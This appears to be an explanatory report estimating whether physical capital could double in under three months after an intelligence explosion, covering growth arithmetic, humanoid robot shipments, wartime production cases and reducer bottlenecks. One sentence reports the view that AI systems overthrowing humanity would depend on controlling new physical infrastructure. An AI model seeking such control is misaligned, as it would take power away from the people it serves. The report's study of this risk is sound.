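# How fast physical capital could double after an intelligence explosion, and whether robotics could bring the doubling time under three months

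## What it means for physical capital to double, and where the three-month mark lies

An industrial explosion is a hypothetical period in which automated factories and robots build more factories and robots, so that physical production grows far faster than it does today. Machines already make machines, but each new factory needs people to staff it, so the supply of workers limits growth. If artificial intelligence (AI) systems could do all the thinking that production requires, and robots all the manual work, that limit would disappear. Factory output could then go into building more factories for as long as materials and energy lasted. The pace of growth would depend on how long physical capital takes to reproduce itself. Physical capital is the stock of machines, robots, buildings, vehicles, power plants and computers used to produce other things.

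The name follows "intelligence explosion," a term the statistician I. J. Good used in 1965. He argued that a machine better than any person at every intellectual task could design even better machines, and that an intelligence explosion would follow. The phrase now usually refers to a period in which AI systems do the research that improves AI, so that their abilities rise very fast. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) warned against confusing this with a general economic speed-up. Software might become much smarter while hardly any new factories are built, and AI systems no cleverer than people could still multiply factories.

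### Why factories would lag behind software

Most writers on the subject expect the intelligence explosion to come first. Davidson and Hadshar (2025) make the fullest argument for that order in *The Industrial Explosion*, a self-described rough research note from the organisation Forethought. They argue that physical production would speed up later because physical tasks are harder to automate. AI research covers a narrower range of tasks than manual work does. Companies already hold documents and meeting notes that show how people do desk work, while data on how people handle objects is expensive to gather. Desk work also happens on a computer, which avoids the difficulties of working with real materials.

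Binder (2026) argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that this gap in ability could be short, because an AI system that could do every remote job could also operate a robot. Doing all those jobs already demands real-time control, spatial reasoning and physical prediction. People have handled radioactive material through remote manipulators since the late 1940s, which suggests that machines under competent control can do skilled work.

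Even so, a short lag in robots' abilities could come with a long lag in their numbers. Davidson and Hadshar expect physical growth to be slower as well as later, for two reasons. The first is that they think robots improve more slowly than AI chips and algorithms. Chips deliver twice the computation per dollar about every two years, and AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less, while they guess that robots double in efficiency every one to four years. That guess relies on figures from Goldman Sachs, which once forecast that robot costs would fall by 15 to 20% a year and later estimated a recent fall of 40%. At 40% a year, robot efficiency would double in about 1.4 years, faster than for chips, which weakens the comparison.

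Their other reason, the time lag in copying, is stronger. A company that has trained an AI system can run millions of copies at once, but a company with a perfect humanoid robot would still need years to build millions more. Building a complex factory also usually takes longer than the months needed to train a leading AI system.

### Robots, capital and output

The number of robots, the stock of all physical capital, and the output of the whole economy get mixed up in discussions of doubling, but they grow at very different speeds today.

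The stock of robots is growing fastest. Factories had 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). That was 9% more than a year earlier and more than double the number seven years earlier. At 9% a year, the stock would double in about eight years. China's stock doubled faster, from 1 million in 2021 to 2 million in 2024, according to China Daily.

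World output has recently doubled about every 20 to 25 years, according to a rough estimate from the podcast Hear This Idea (2024). Physical capital has no widely cited count like the one for robots, but over the long run capital and output have grown at roughly the same pace in rich economies. It is therefore reasonable to infer that capital also takes two or three decades to double. According to Binder, growth is this slow because people consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Additional factories would also be of little use without extra workers to staff them.

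Fast growth in the number of robots can therefore add very little to the world's physical capital. Davidson and Hadshar estimated in 2025 that companies had built fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots in total. If that number doubled every three months for a year, there would still be fewer than 1.6 million, and they would make up a tiny share of the world's physical capital. Davidson and Hadshar make this point too, although they give their estimates as doubling times for robots and other machines that do physical work.

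Output can mislead in other ways. A plant that adds a night shift produces more with no new equipment, and a country that diverts steel from cars to machine tools adds capital while making fewer cars. Money values are even more misleading. Binder measures physical output and does not try to convert it into gross domestic product (GDP), because machines that make more machines would push down the prices needed for the conversion. For the same reason, a doubling of physical capital has to mean twice as much productive equipment, whatever its price.

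If every industry expands at the same rate, robots, capital and output double together. But in the early doublings, industries would grow at very different rates, because robots would start from almost nothing and power plants from a very large base.

### The arithmetic of a three-month doubling

A stock that grows at a continuous rate g per year multiplies by e^(gt) in t years. It doubles when e^(gT) = 2, so the doubling time is T = 0.693/g. To double in three months, or 0.25 years, the stock needs a growth rate of g = 0.693/0.25, or 2.77 per year. At that rate it doubles four times in a year and becomes sixteen times as large. That is an annual increase of 1,500%, compared with current economic growth of about 3%.

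Payback time, the time a piece of capital takes to produce output worth its own cost, makes the requirement more concrete. Suppose owners reinvest all output immediately. If capital pays for itself in P years, each unit adds 1/P units of new capital per year, so the growth rate is g = 1/P and the doubling time is T = 0.693 × P. Doubling in three months therefore requires a payback time of 3/0.693, or about 4.3 months. The payback time is longer than the doubling time because new machines start producing before the old ones have paid for themselves.

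| Doubling time | Growth rate per year | Growth in one year | Payback time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.35 | 1.4 times | 35 months |
| 1 year | 0.69 | 2 times | 17 months |
| 6 months | 1.39 | 4 times | 8.7 months |
| 3 months | 2.77 | 16 times | 4.3 months |
| 1 month | 8.32 | 4,096 times | 1.4 months |

Instant and total reinvestment is a generous assumption. If people consumed half of the output, the payback time would have to fall to about 2.2 months for capital to double in three months. It would have to be shorter still if there were any delay between paying for a machine and switching it on, or if some output had to replace worn-out machines.

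A payback time of 4.3 months would have to apply to the full cost of all the capital being copied, taken together. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a four-part series published on the forum LessWrong in spring 2026, uses US input-output tables, the official accounts of what every industry buys from every other industry. It estimates that a $30,000 humanoid robot doing work worth $30 an hour around the clock would pay for itself in about six weeks, but that a whole automated economy would take about a year to double. The robot is a small part of what has to be copied. The rest includes the factory that built it, the steelworks that supplied the factory, the power station that ran both, and the machinery that made all of these.

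### Which doublings count as early

Davidson and Hadshar divide an industrial explosion into three stages. In the stage of AI-directed human labour, people still do the manual work, but AI systems tell them how. Workers might wear phones with cameras and microphones so that an AI system could watch them and advise them in real time. It would also redesign the processes of whole factories and coordinate many people on complicated projects. This stage needs no new robotics, so it could begin early, and Davidson and Hadshar think it might raise physical output about tenfold. But this is a one-off gain, because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work.

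In the stage of fully autonomous robot factories, machines replace human workers. Davidson and Hadshar describe equipment spread over many factories, each making parts for machines that make parts for other machines, until the collection as a whole can reproduce, rather than a single robot that builds a copy of itself. Many of the robots might be humanoid at first, because most existing equipment suits a human body, and more specialised designs would take over later.

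The last stage is nanotechnology, in which machines working at the scale of atoms would build larger structures. Doubling times would shrink again because small things can copy themselves faster than large ones, just as bacteria reproduce faster than animals. Davidson and Hadshar suggest a limit of days or weeks, based on the breeding rates of fruit flies and rats.

In the question of a three-month doubling, "early" means the first few doublings once factories need no human labour, at the start of the robot-factory stage. This excludes nanotechnology and the one-off gain from better-directed workers. The starting point is blurred, because automation would spread task by task and people would keep the jobs at which they held the largest advantage. The stages might also happen in a different order. Davidson and Hadshar allow that AI systems could develop advanced nanotechnology quickly, before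 ordinary industry expands much, in which case the early doublings could be much faster than one would expect from present-day equipment.

In the discussion under the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, its author separates two starting speeds: how fast production could grow with today's equipment, and how fast it could grow with the same technology but a mix of equipment suited to growth. The estimate of about a year assumes the suitable mix. Today's economy has too many shops and offices and too few machine tools, and would need several years to reach that mix.

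A three-month doubling time is a quarter of that one-year estimate. It is still far longer than the eventual limit of days or weeks, so the argument is more about how soon a three-month doubling could happen than about whether it is physically possible.

### What depends on the speed

A head start matters more when growth is faster. Binder points out that with yearly doublings, a two-year head start means four times the production. With three-month doublings, the same head start would mean eight extra doublings, or 256 times the production, and a six-month head start would be enough for four times the production. Davidson and Hadshar think that a country ahead in AI and robotics could use a fast industrial explosion to gain a decisive economic and military advantage.

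In Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss a stronger version, in which an economy twice the size of its rival's could have the equivalent of a 30-year technological lead. That is open to doubt, because economies took decades to double in the past, and technology improved during that time. A country that doubled its industry by copying existing factories would have more weapons than its rival, but not necessarily better ones.

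New factories would also supply the chips and electricity that AI developers need in quantity, so Davidson and Hadshar expect an industrial explosion to speed up the intelligence explosion. The industrial explosion would also provide laboratories and test equipment, without which some technologies may not advance much faster.

Faster doubling also leaves less time to respond. In the year a legislature might need to pass a law, automated industry would grow twofold if capital doubled yearly, and sixteenfold if capital doubled every three months. Davidson and Hadshar add that many of the ways AI systems could overthrow humanity depend on their controlling new physical infrastructure, so building it faster would bring that danger closer.

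### Where the idea comes from

An early formal model came from the economist Robin Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, a paper that later writers date variously to 1998 and 2001. Hanson took a standard growth model and let computers do the work of people once they became cheap enough. Steady growth in the model follows the formula

g = (a + αh + γp) / (1 − β − γ)

where a is the yearly improvement in general technology, h the growth of the human population and p the rate at which computer prices fall. The other letters are, roughly, the shares of output that go to human labour (α), to ordinary capital (β) and to computers (γ). Hanson set a at 1%, h at 1.5% and β at one half, and let computer prices halve every two years. With human labour at 25% and computers at 2%, output grows by 4.3% a year and doubles every 16 years. When machines take over all the work, labour's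 25% moves across to computers. Growth jumps to 45% a year, and output doubles every 18 months.

Raising the shares by a fifth brought the doubling time below six months, which is presumably why Yudkowsky summarised the result as a doubling time "on the order of months". Because the result is so sensitive to the shares, the model is a poor guide to a three-month threshold. Raising them by a fifth cuts the formula's denominator from 0.23 to about 0.08, and a slightly larger increase would take it to zero, where steady growth has no solution. Keeping a few jobs exclusively for people lengthened the doubling time to 27 months. Hanson also assumed that capital appears instantly and never wears out, so the model leaves out how long a factory takes to build. Most of the extra growth in the model comes from falling computer prices. The paper cites a separate projection by Hanson, based on historical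 trends, that put the switch to doublings of one or two years at around 2025, but world output has not made that switch.

In a 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Carl Shulman, a researcher on advanced AI, discussed how quickly robots from existing factories could take over the economy. *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI* (Wiblin and Harris, 2024), a later interview, includes objections to the speed of doubling. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do the work people do.) The academic economists Trammell and Korinek concluded that automating production alone, so that machines can replicate themselves, would raise growth dramatically, while automating research might not be transformative by itself.

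Davidson and Hadshar's note followed in May 2025, and the input-output series a year later. In August 2026 Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, presented the input-output calculation as his own work in an essay for general readers. None of this work has been peer reviewed, and the note and the series are not fully independent. Davidson and Hadshar thank Binder and a colleague, Constantin Arnscheidt, for suggesting one of their two methods. Davidson commented on the series, which builds on earlier work by Arnscheidt. Their agreement on a doubling time of about a year is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two separate research groups would be.

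## How far robots have come, and how fast their production can grow beforehand

An industrial explosion would start with whatever robots existed when AI systems became able to run them. At the end of 2026 the world has about 5 million industrial robots, most of which repeat programmed movements, and probably fewer than 100,000 humanoids, few of which work in factories. Humanoid sales are doubling every six or seven months. Doubling physical capital in three months would require about twice that growth rate, across all physical capital rather than one new product.

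### Robots in use and robots sold

Industrial robots are a mature product whose numbers grow slowly. Factories installed more than 600,000 of them in 2025, including 354,000 in China, according to the International Federation of Robotics. The world's stock grew by about 410,000 over the year, which implies that about 190,000 older machines left service. The federation forecasts 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029. At that pace, annual installations would take more than nine years to double. That is close to the recent pace. The federation's *Global Robot Demand in Factories Doubles Over 10 Years* (2025) put installations in 2024 at 542,000, more than twice the number ten years before.

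The International Federation of Robotics' *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (2026) valued a year's installations at $16.7 billion. If that figure covers the 542,000 robots installed in 2024, the average price was about $31,000. Buyers also paid heavily for programming because, as Binder points out, robots that couldn't see or think needed instructions for every movement.

Counts of humanoid robots are much less certain. The federation counted about 7,000 sales in 2025, while Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated that companies built about 16,000 (Denain and Rivière, *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, 2026). For the first half of 2026, the market research firm Counterpoint put shipments at over 22,000 (The Standard, *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot*), and the Californian firm Smart Analytics Global put them at 19,100 (WAM, *China humanoid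 makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says*, 2026).

Chinese trade groups claim far higher shipments. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) cites an industry alliance's claim that Chinese companies alone shipped over 30,000 humanoid robots in those six months. 廖's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026) reports a claim of over 40,000 from Zhang Feng, the head of a national industry body. The most recent count is Counterpoint's, which the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026). It puts shipments at more than 16,000 in the third quarter and more than 38,000 from January to September.

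| Who counted | Period | Humanoids |
|---|---|---|
| International Federation of Robotics | 2025 | about 7,000 sold |
| Denain and Rivière | 2025 | about 16,000 built |
| Smart Analytics Global | January to June 2026 | 19,100 shipped |
| Counterpoint | January to June 2026 | over 22,000 shipped |
| Chinese industry alliance | January to June 2026 | over 30,000 shipped, Chinese companies only |
| Zhang Feng | January to June 2026 | over 40,000 shipped, from China only |
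| Counterpoint | January to September 2026 | over 38,000 shipped |

Part of the disagreement is over what counts as a humanoid. The federation requires a human-like appearance and autonomous operation in places designed for people, but does not require legs, according to The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*. It excludes consumer and military models. The federation's press release, in LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), describes the 7,000 as full-size robots taller than 140 cm. That probably excludes the most widely shipped humanoid model, the child-sized G1 from the Chinese company Unitree.

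Counts of humanoid robots also depend on whether they include wheeled models. Unitree complains that its main rival, AgiBot, counts robots with a human torso on a wheeled base (El Diario Web, *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año*, 2026). AgiBot led the first half of 2026 with about 9,700 robots to Unitree's roughly 7,000, but Unitree implies that it would lead if only two-legged robots were counted. The distinction matters little for factory work, since most factory floors are flat.

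The growth rate of robot shipments is less uncertain than their number. Smart Analytics Global counted 5,100 shipments in the first half of 2025 and 19,100 in the first half of 2026, a doubling every 6.3 months. Counterpoint expects more than 50,000 for 2026, roughly three times the 2025 total, or a doubling about every seven months. Bank of America forecast 90,000 for the year. By Counterpoint's count, reaching that total would require 52,000 shipments in the last quarter, more than in the first three quarters combined.

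Counterpoint's 38,000 and the roughly 16,000 that companies built in 2025, allowing a few thousand more for earlier years, add up to under 60,000 by the end of September. The ceiling of 100,000 that Davidson and Hadshar gave in 2025 would therefore still hold at the end of 2026, unless the higher Chinese claims are right.

Humanoids already cost about as much as industrial robots, or less. Unitree sells the G1 for around $13,500, and Binder reports that Tesla is aiming for $20,000 for its full-size Optimus. Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) puts AgiBot's revenue for the first half of 2026 at close to $300 million. Divided among 9,700 robots, that is at most about $31,000 each. These prices are at or below the bottom of Davidson and Hadshar's 2025 estimate that a humanoid costs $30,000 to $150,000 to produce. But the cheap models are small,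 and their low price matters only if they can do the job.

American companies ship far fewer humanoids than the Chinese leaders but announce larger targets. In October 2026 Tesla said that it had begun making Optimus on high-volume lines in Fremont, California, in a space where it used to build cars. It did not say how many it had built or give a price, according to Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus* (2026). Elon Musk wants to make 20,000 a week by the end of 2027, according to ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production* (2026). That would be just over a million a year, or about sixteen times the whole industry's shipment rate in the third quarter of 2026. Musk told investors to expect slow growth and setbacks at first.

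### What the robots can and cannot do

Most humanoid robots do not yet do the kind of work that would build more factories. According to Counterpoint, 33.6% of humanoid shipments in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment and shows, 27% to research and producing training data, and 19% to guiding visitors in public places. Manufacturing and logistics took 12.8% and 4.9%, or about 3,900 robots together. By comparison, factories were installing more than 300,000 industrial robots every six months.

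Smart Analytics Global, by contrast, says industrial and commercial uses made up more than 70% of shipments in the same period. The two firms' findings may be compatible, because "commercial" could include a robot that greets customers or performs at a trade fair. Counterpoint's breakdown is more useful for studying an industrial explosion.

IT之家 reports that most of the growth in the third quarter came from robots serving the public in parks and shops, while manufacturing and warehouse projects remained at the proof-of-concept stage. Counterpoint expects clearer growth in manufacturing and warehouses in the first half of 2027. UBTech, a Chinese maker, went from 4.4% of shipments in the first half to 19.8% in the third quarter. By a rough calculation, it accounted for more than half of the increase in the industry's quarterly shipments. Its rise was due in large part to a new line of lifelike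 robots for reception desks and exhibitions. AgiBot's quarterly shipments hardly changed.

AgiBot's wheeled robots load and unload machines and do some assembly for electronics and car-parts companies, and UBTech now expects to ship 5,000 of its Walker S factory robots in 2026. Carmakers were early customers, but Susanne Bieller, secretary general of the International Federation of Robotics, said they were running trials with single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers of robots in their plants.

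In its summary for 2025, the federation said that most humanoid applications were specialised and often needed a person to control the robot from a distance. Denain and Rivière write that most of today's humanoids cannot do much useful work. Robots with simpler bodies are sometimes further along. According to Binder, current systems can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers, after training on recordings of people operating the machines remotely.

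El Diario Web describes long, complicated tasks as one of the robots' weakest points and a barrier to using them in factories. Developers hope to improve performance on these tasks by combining a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and instructions into movements, with a world model, which predicts how a scene will change so that the robot can plan ahead instead of only reacting.

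Robots also need to be reliable. A robot that completes a task nine times out of ten in a laboratory might still be useless on a production line, where each failure stops the machines on either side of it. According to the federation's *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026*, humanoids must match conventional automation on cycle times, energy use, maintenance costs and durability, among other things, to compete with it. Musk said that getting Optimus to run for long periods without frequent repairs was a major hurdle. According to IT之家's account of Counterpoint's research, robots in shops, which may stay open around the clock and change their stock often, run into faults that laboratory benchmarks miss.

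AgiBot has proposed a measure that would capture some of this. It multiplies the number of active robots by the hours they work autonomously and by their output relative to a standard, as 聯合新聞網's *智元上半年營收近百億 拿下全球人形機器人43%市占* explains. A thousand robots that each worked ten hours at half the standard output would score 5,000, as would 250 robots that each worked twenty hours at full output. AgiBot has a commercial interest because it sells robots, but its formula is a better guide to productive capacity than shipments are. Useful robot work could grow much faster than the number of robots while hours and speed improved, but that growth could slow once the robots were running nearly all the time.

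The Standard's *Unitree's quarterly revenue surges 70pc in test for China's robotics sector* reports that Chinese regulators were slowing stock-market listings of humanoid makers while they examined whether revenue from state-backed projects reflected real commercial demand. If much of that revenue does not, public money and publicity explain the recent doubling time better than the robots' usefulness does.

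### How fast production is growing, by type of robot

Denain and Rivière estimate how quickly robot production could grow if robots suddenly became able to do most manual tasks. They look at how fast production grew in comparable past cases, and they separately work out what would run short. They assume that ordinary human engineers, managers and workers run the expansion, and they set aside the possibility that robots would help to build robots. Their estimates therefore apply to the period before an industrial explosion, or to its very beginning.

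| Type | Production in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 trend |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (robot dogs) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 98 months |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 42 months |
| Drones | 16 million | 33 months |

These figures are for robots built each year, whereas the International Federation of Robotics' 5 million is the existing stock. If production kept doubling at a steady pace, the stock would eventually double at the same pace.

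The average doubling time across the five types of robot is about three years, but humanoid production doubles every six months, sixteen times as fast as production of robotic arms. Denain and Rivière distrust the six-month figure because it is easier to go from a few hundred robots to a few thousand than from 500,000 to a million, and because most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing. If the trend continued, companies would build about 75 million humanoids in 2031, a projection they consider much more speculative than those for other types.

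They trust the figure for quadrupeds more, which people buy for inspection and security work. Chinese manufacturers have undercut the American company Boston Dynamics by more than 90%, and their cheapest models now cost about $1,600. Production of a robot with real customers has thus kept doubling every ten months, at five times the scale of humanoids in 2025.

Humanoid shipments in 2026 have so far stayed close to their earlier trend, but forecasters still expect growth to slow. 聯合新聞網's *上市後首份季報 宇樹科技第3季淨利潤年降17.3%* reports that the bank JPMorgan raised its forecast of Unitree's humanoid sales in 2028 from 41,000 to 111,000, after Unitree's chairman said that a breakthrough in AI for the physical world might come within one to three years. He had earlier thought it could take up to ten years. The bank also raised Unitree's expected share of the world market from 8% to 21%. Dividing sales by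 share gives a world market of about 510,000 humanoids before the change and 530,000 after it, so the bank's implied forecast for humanoids in general barely rose. Growth in world sales from 50,000 in 2026 to 530,000 in 2028 would mean a doubling about every seven months.

Other forecasts are lower, with Smart Analytics Global expecting half a million humanoids a year by 2030 and Bank of America expecting 1.2 million. All of these forecasts assume some further progress in robots' abilities, but not the sudden arrival of robots that can do nearly any manual job.

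### How fast production has grown after sudden demand

Demand for a robot that could replace most manual workers would be enormous, so production may grow faster than peacetime trends suggest. Denain and Rivière collected cases in which a war forced manufacturers to expand quickly. The doubling times below follow from the yearly multipliers they give.

| Product | Growth per year before | Growth per year after | Doubling time after |
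|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 times | 2.8 times | 8 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 times | 4.47 times | 5.6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 times | 1.91 times | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1 times | 4.65 times | 5.4 months |
| First-person-view drones, Ukraine war | 1.11 times | 1.32 times | 30 months |
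| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | about 1 times | 1.7 times | 16 months |

Synthetic rubber production grew fastest of the cases here, but at less than a third of the sixteenfold yearly growth that a three-month doubling requires. It was a single product that started from almost nothing while a government directed an entire economy towards war, and building the industry still took four years.

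The table's drone growth rate of only 32% a year looks odd, because Denain and Rivière also say that production of these drones rose from small workshops to over 2 million a year. The row may cover a wider class of drones. If so, production of the drones that soldiers wanted grew much faster than the table suggests.

Denain and Rivière find that the shock raised the yearly multiplier by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2 in the cases they consider most comparable. They apply the same factor to robots. Production of quadrupeds, which doubles every ten months, multiplies by about 2.3 each year. Raising that by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2 gives a yearly multiplier of 3.2 to 5.1, so production would double about every five to seven months. The published range is five to eight months. For arms, wheeled robots and drones, it is 10 to 16 months.

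The same calculation for the humanoid trend would give a doubling time of just under four months at the top end, the closest any figure in the report comes to three months. Denain and Rivière do not make that calculation. They assume instead that humanoid growth slows to a nine-month doubling time by the end of 2027, when companies would be building about 200,000 a year. If a demand shock then accelerated growth for three years, output would reach between 10 and 30 million a year by the end of 2030.

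Production of peacetime consumer products has grown more slowly. Electric-car sales grew from about 3 million in 2020 to about 17 million in 2024, doubling every 19 months. Smartphone sales rose from roughly 120 million in 2007 to 1.4 billion in 2015, doubling every two and a quarter years. Annual solar installations rose from under 20 gigawatts in 2010 to about 600 gigawatts in 2024, doubling in a little under three years. All three products had eager buyers and falling prices. Companies could have expanded faster if customers had been willing to pay almost anything. Still, these rates suggest that a doubling time of six months rarely lasts once annual sales reach the millions.

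It is hard to know whether the wartime cases overstate or understate how fast robot production could grow. Replacing manual labour would be worth more than any military contract, and would attract more capital. But wartime governments could order car factories to make tanks, and no robot company can order them to make robots.

### Factories and gearboxes

Denain and Rivière's second approach leads to lower numbers, because new capacity takes time to build and some parts would run short.

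By one estimate, a company with unlimited money could build a robot factory in China in six to nine months, although 10 to 12 months is more typical. In most Western countries the same project takes two years or longer, so it would often be quicker to convert a car plant, which takes six to ten months. Until the new plants open, output cannot rise far above its existing trend.

Space and staff look manageable. Building 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet of factory, or roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. About 40,000 people could build them and between 40,000 and 120,000 could run them. These figures are shaky because they are based on the American company Agility's goal of making 10,000 robots a year in a 70,000-square-foot factory. Denain and Rivière cut that target by 40% to be cautious, but the factory currently makes only 150 to 500 robots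 a year. However, the output per square foot they assume matches that of car plants, which supports it better than Agility's plans do.

Components are a tighter limit. The scarce one is the precision reducer, a gearbox between a motor and a joint. Electric motors spin fast with little turning force, and a reducer lowers the speed and raises the force so that a small motor can lift a heavy limb. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them. Cameras, batteries, bearings and wiring aren't a problem, since other industries already buy them in vast quantities.

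The current supply of reducers caps production at about 500,000 humanoids a year. Denain and Rivière's typical humanoid has six planetary reducers, which suit joints that carry weight, such as those in the thighs, and four cycloidal reducers, often in the elbows. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, enough of each for 500,000 robots. Current output of a third type, the strain wave gear, which is compact enough for wrists and fingers, would support about a million.

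When the report appeared in April 2026, the cap of 500,000 humanoids a year was about 30 times annual production. If companies ship 50,000 in 2026, the cap is now only ten times production, and output doubling every six or seven months would reach it in about two years. The cap would be lower in practice, because the calculation allots the world's entire supply of planetary and cycloidal reducers to humanoids and leaves none for quadrupeds or industrial machinery. If Tesla's Optimus used as many of these reducers as the typical design, the company's target of a million robots a year would take twice the number that the world now makes.

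Manufacturers can make more reducers. The parts must be accurate to within micrometres, but they don't need the clean rooms or nanometre precision of chipmaking. Chinese suppliers are already expanding and accepting lower profits, as they did in solar panels and electric-car batteries. Denain and Rivière expect output to double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 even without a surge in demand. If demand does surge, they think a 10- to 30-fold increase is plausible.

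That increase is the source of an often-cited range of 5 to 15 million humanoids a year by 2030. The range describes how many robots the supply of reducers could support after a demand shock, rather than how many robots companies would actually build. To estimate actual production, Denain and Rivière assume that the shock comes at the end of 2027 and that companies spend much of 2028 building factories. They consider 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million plausible. More than 15 million would require unusual luck and probably simpler robots.

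In the third quarter of 2026, companies were shipping humanoids at a rate of about 64,000 a year. Growing from that rate to the achievable range implies a doubling every 9 to 11 months, and growing to the plausible range implies one every 7 or 8 months. Both are well above three months, even though the scenario assumes intense demand and starts from a very small industry.

Other parts could become scarce before production reached those levels. Current supplies of torque sensors and high-resolution encoders, which measure force and position, would support about 1.25 million humanoids a year. Roller screws would support 1.5 million and servo motors about 4.5 million. Denain and Rivière warn that public data on these parts is poor and that true output is probably higher. But a company that secured enough gearboxes would soon have to expand several other supply chains, each of which would need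 its own factories.

More dexterous robots would make the shortage worse. The current Optimus has about 50 actuators, or powered joints, in each hand, and if the rest of the industry copied it, each robot might need three times as many reducers. But many early jobs in warehouses and light manufacturing don't require such hands. Better software can also make up for simpler hardware. For example, the robotics company Physical Intelligence has done high-precision tasks with plain grippers.

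### Whether general AI would bring capable robots with it

Demand for robots would surge sooner if AI systems that can do all remote work could also control robots well. The gap between automating office work and automating factories would then mostly be the time needed to build the machines. If physical skill instead required years of separate research, robot production might grow slowly during those years because customers would have little reason to buy robots.

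Binder takes the first view and argues that hardware has not been the obstacle for decades. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, but they lacked the intelligence to deal with anything unexpected. Remote machines have built underwater structures and performed surgery when a human operator supplied the intelligence. Robot hands do not need to be as good as human hands either. Amputees have farmed and welded with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers worked by a cable and no sense of touch.

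He adds that dexterity matters so much today because people designed production around human hands. A robot doesn't need to grip a drill and pull its trigger if an engineer can mount the drill on its arm. An AI system that could do all remote work could presumably redesign many workstations this way, but someone would have to build the equipment for each new layout.

The examples show that skilled remote work is possible, but they are weaker evidence that it would be fast or cheap. Binder acknowledges that remote control was worthwhile only where a person could not be present. Surgeons and companies that employ divers will accept slow, expensive machinery for that reason, but a gearbox manufacturer will not. An amputee with a hook also often has another hand, and can feel an object's weight and resistance through the arm. Touch would matter most in jobs such as threading a cable or seating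 a connector, where the hand hides the work from view.

Teleoperated humanoids suggest that better control would not be enough by itself to make humanoids commercially viable. Human intelligence already controls these robots, yet the International Federation of Robotics still sees no strong business case for humanoids, particularly in industry, and calls for more robust manipulation. This evidence is only partial, because a teleoperated robot has to cover the operator's wages as well as its own cost, and cheap AI control would remove the wages.

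Another objection, which Davidson and Hadshar stress, is the cost of gathering data on physical work. Companies are now buying robots specifically to collect this data. Tesla is using the first Optimus robots from its Fremont line to gather training data in an internal programme before it gives them any productive work.

How much this matters depends on the AI system. Current models need many examples, whereas a person can learn to drive an excavator in weeks. Binder's argument concerns a system that can do any remote job, including those that require learning on the job. Such a system would probably need far less physical data than today's models. If AI companies instead automated office work by training on huge amounts of office data, the resulting systems could still learn slowly, in which case automating physical work would remain a separate and expensive project.

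Intelligence helps less with wear. An AI system might design a better joint in an afternoon, but showing that it lasts 10,000 hours takes about 14 months of continuous running, unless engineers can speed up the test with heavier loads or higher temperatures. Industrial arms have been refined this way for decades, while most humanoids are less than two years old. Humanoids also have many more joints, carry their own batteries and sometimes fall over.

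Binder's argument is therefore stronger for robots in general than for humanoids. Capable AI could first improve the 5 million industrial robots already in factories, by adding cameras and replacing fixed programs with flexible control. These machines are durable and precise, but most cannot move around, so they could not take over construction, maintenance or transport. Companies would need very large numbers of mobile machines for those jobs. Even if they built a constant 10 million humanoids a year, and each worked day and night and did as much as three people, matching the work of a billion manual labourers would take more than 30 years.

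## How fast automated capital would reproduce with today's methods

If companies had AI systems and robots that could do every job, but factories, mines and power stations otherwise worked as they do now, the most careful estimates suggest that physical capital would double in about a year. The most detailed calculation gives six months under its most generous assumptions, with free labour and machines that never stop. Doubling in three months would require growth twice that fast.

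### Two rough estimates

Davidson and Hadshar made two quick estimates in an appendix to their note. One compares the yearly value added of US factories, which is the value of their output minus the materials and services they buy, with the value of the plant they use. According to the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), the US government's economic statistics agency, manufacturing had value added of $2.6 trillion in 2022 and physical capital of $5.4 trillion. The note gives both figures in billions, but they must be trillions, because *The AI Industrial Explosion* puts the plant and equipment of all US private industry at about $27 trillion. Dividing 5.4 by 2.6 gives about two years, which Davidson and Hadshar treat as the doubling time.

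The two-year figure is strictly a payback time, and it ignores both compounding and wear. If new machines start work at once, capital that pays for itself in 2.1 years doubles in about 17 months. If 8% of the plant also wore out each year, the growth rate would fall from 0.48 to 0.40 per year and the doubling time would rise to about 21 months. The two omissions nearly cancel out, so two years is a fair estimate of the doubling time.

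Davidson and Hadshar then adjust for automation. Labour makes up very roughly half the cost of producing physical capital, and they expect the gain from running factories day and night to outweigh the cost of the robots that replace it. They also think that highly capable AI managers could get two to four times as much out of the same plant. These adjustments bring their estimate of the doubling time down to between six months and a year.

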